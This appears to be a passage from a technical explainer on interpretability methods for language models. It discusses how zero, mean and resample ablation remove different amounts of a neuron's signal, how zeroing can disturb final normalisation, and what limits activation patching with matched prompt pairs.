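Interventions can mislead even when the analyst wants the total effect, because there are several ways to "remove" a component. Analysts usually set its activity to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Ahmad and colleagues show that these methods remove different amounts of the signal, and that the amount varies from prompt to prompt.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 2, doesn't distinguish the two statements, so the signal is the neuron's difference from it, +1 or −1. Setting the neuron to zero to remove its signal changes that difference to −2. This doubles the signal's strength for both statements and also reverses its sign for the true one.

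Setting a component to zero can also disturb the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda found cases where zeroing a head in the last attention layer raised the correct word's logit, even though the head's output had contributed positively to it. No later component in that model could have compensated, so the whole increase came from the normalisation.

Moving a component gradually between its values on two matching prompts avoids some of these problems, because the analyst chooses how much of the signal to remove. But this requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the property of interest. Such pairs are easy to write for true and false statements and much harder to write for a long answer. The result also applies only to the contrast between those prompts. As the experiments with names showed, a head can rank near the top with one kind of corrupted prompt and much lower with another.
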